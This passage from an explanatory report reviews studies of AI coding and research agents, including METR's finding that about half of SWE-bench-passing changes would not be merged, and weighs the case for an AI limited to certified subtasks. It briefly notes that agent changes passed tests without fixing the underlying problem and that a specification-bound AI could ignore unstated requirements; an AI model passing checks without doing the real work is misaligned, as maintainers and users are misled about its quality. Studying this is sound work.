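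METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) concludes, after adjusting for inconsistency in maintainers' decisions, that they would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the benchmark's tests. OpenAI's audits had already found that these tests also often reject correct work.

The Decoder reports that many of the rejections were for functional errors rather than style, where the change passed the tests but didn't fix the underlying problem. A more complete specification would have caught such errors, which is partly good news for certified work. Requirements about how a change fits the rest of the program are harder to write down in advance, and an AI that only had to meet a specification could ignore them.

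METR warns against treating the result as a limit on what AI can do. The agents had only one try, whereas a human developer would revise the change after a reviewer's comments. The agents also date from mid-2024 to late 2025, and later ones may do better.

### Research

Researchers spend much of their time on engineering, such as writing the code for an experiment and running it, so engineering that takes less effort might speed them up considerably. Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* using what they call shadow evaluations. They gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, along with six days and thousands of dollars of computing. The papers' authors then graded the results.

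The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on either question, and the original authors rejected both results. The method avoids the weaknesses of earlier tests, which either used narrow tasks with checkable answers or relied on overstretched peer reviewers. However, two papers are a tiny sample, and authors may prefer their own way of answering their question.

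The result supports Brooks and Wentworth, because the agents' engineering was almost useless without good decisions about what to build and what the results meant. But the agents had to make those decisions themselves. A researcher who made the decisions and delegated only the engineering might finish a paper much sooner. The experiment did not test this arrangement, which is closer to how people would use an AI limited to certified subtasks.

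### How these systems differ from a certified-subtasks-only AI

None of these systems worked under the full restriction. Epoch AI's runs came closest, but they were not part of a larger project. AlphaEvolve's answers had to satisfy a scoring program, but a simulator tests only the cases it covers, and Google treated the system as a useful tool rather than a possible adversary. More than half of the main results in OpenAI's release had no formal proof at the time of release.

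The coding agents differ most from a restricted AI. They read the whole program, decide how to arrange a change and respond to criticism. A restricted AI could do none of this, and people would have to write formal specifications for the work it did do, so the 30% rise in releases probably overstates what it would achieve in similar projects.

On the other hand, certificates would remove the need to check whether code meets its specification, a growing burden in the coding studies. If review is holding releases back, the same figures understate the value of certified work. The GitHub estimates put a rough limit on this effect. Even if certificates eliminated all the work up to and including the pull request, releases would rise only about 1.3 times unless people moved to the later stages, and existing tools have already achieved that increase.

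The software studies also don't measure the benefit Baldwin and Clark thought most important, which is making many versions of a part and keeping the best. Developers usually ask for one working change. AlphaEvolve does search through many versions, and its gains ranged from removing bits that other software would have removed anyway to freeing 0.7% of Google's computing capacity.

Certificates would probably matter more for chips than for most software. The company that He and colleagues studied could merge changes after a light review because it could undo a bad change the same day. A chip company that finds a faulty block after manufacture has to revise the design and manufacture the chip again.
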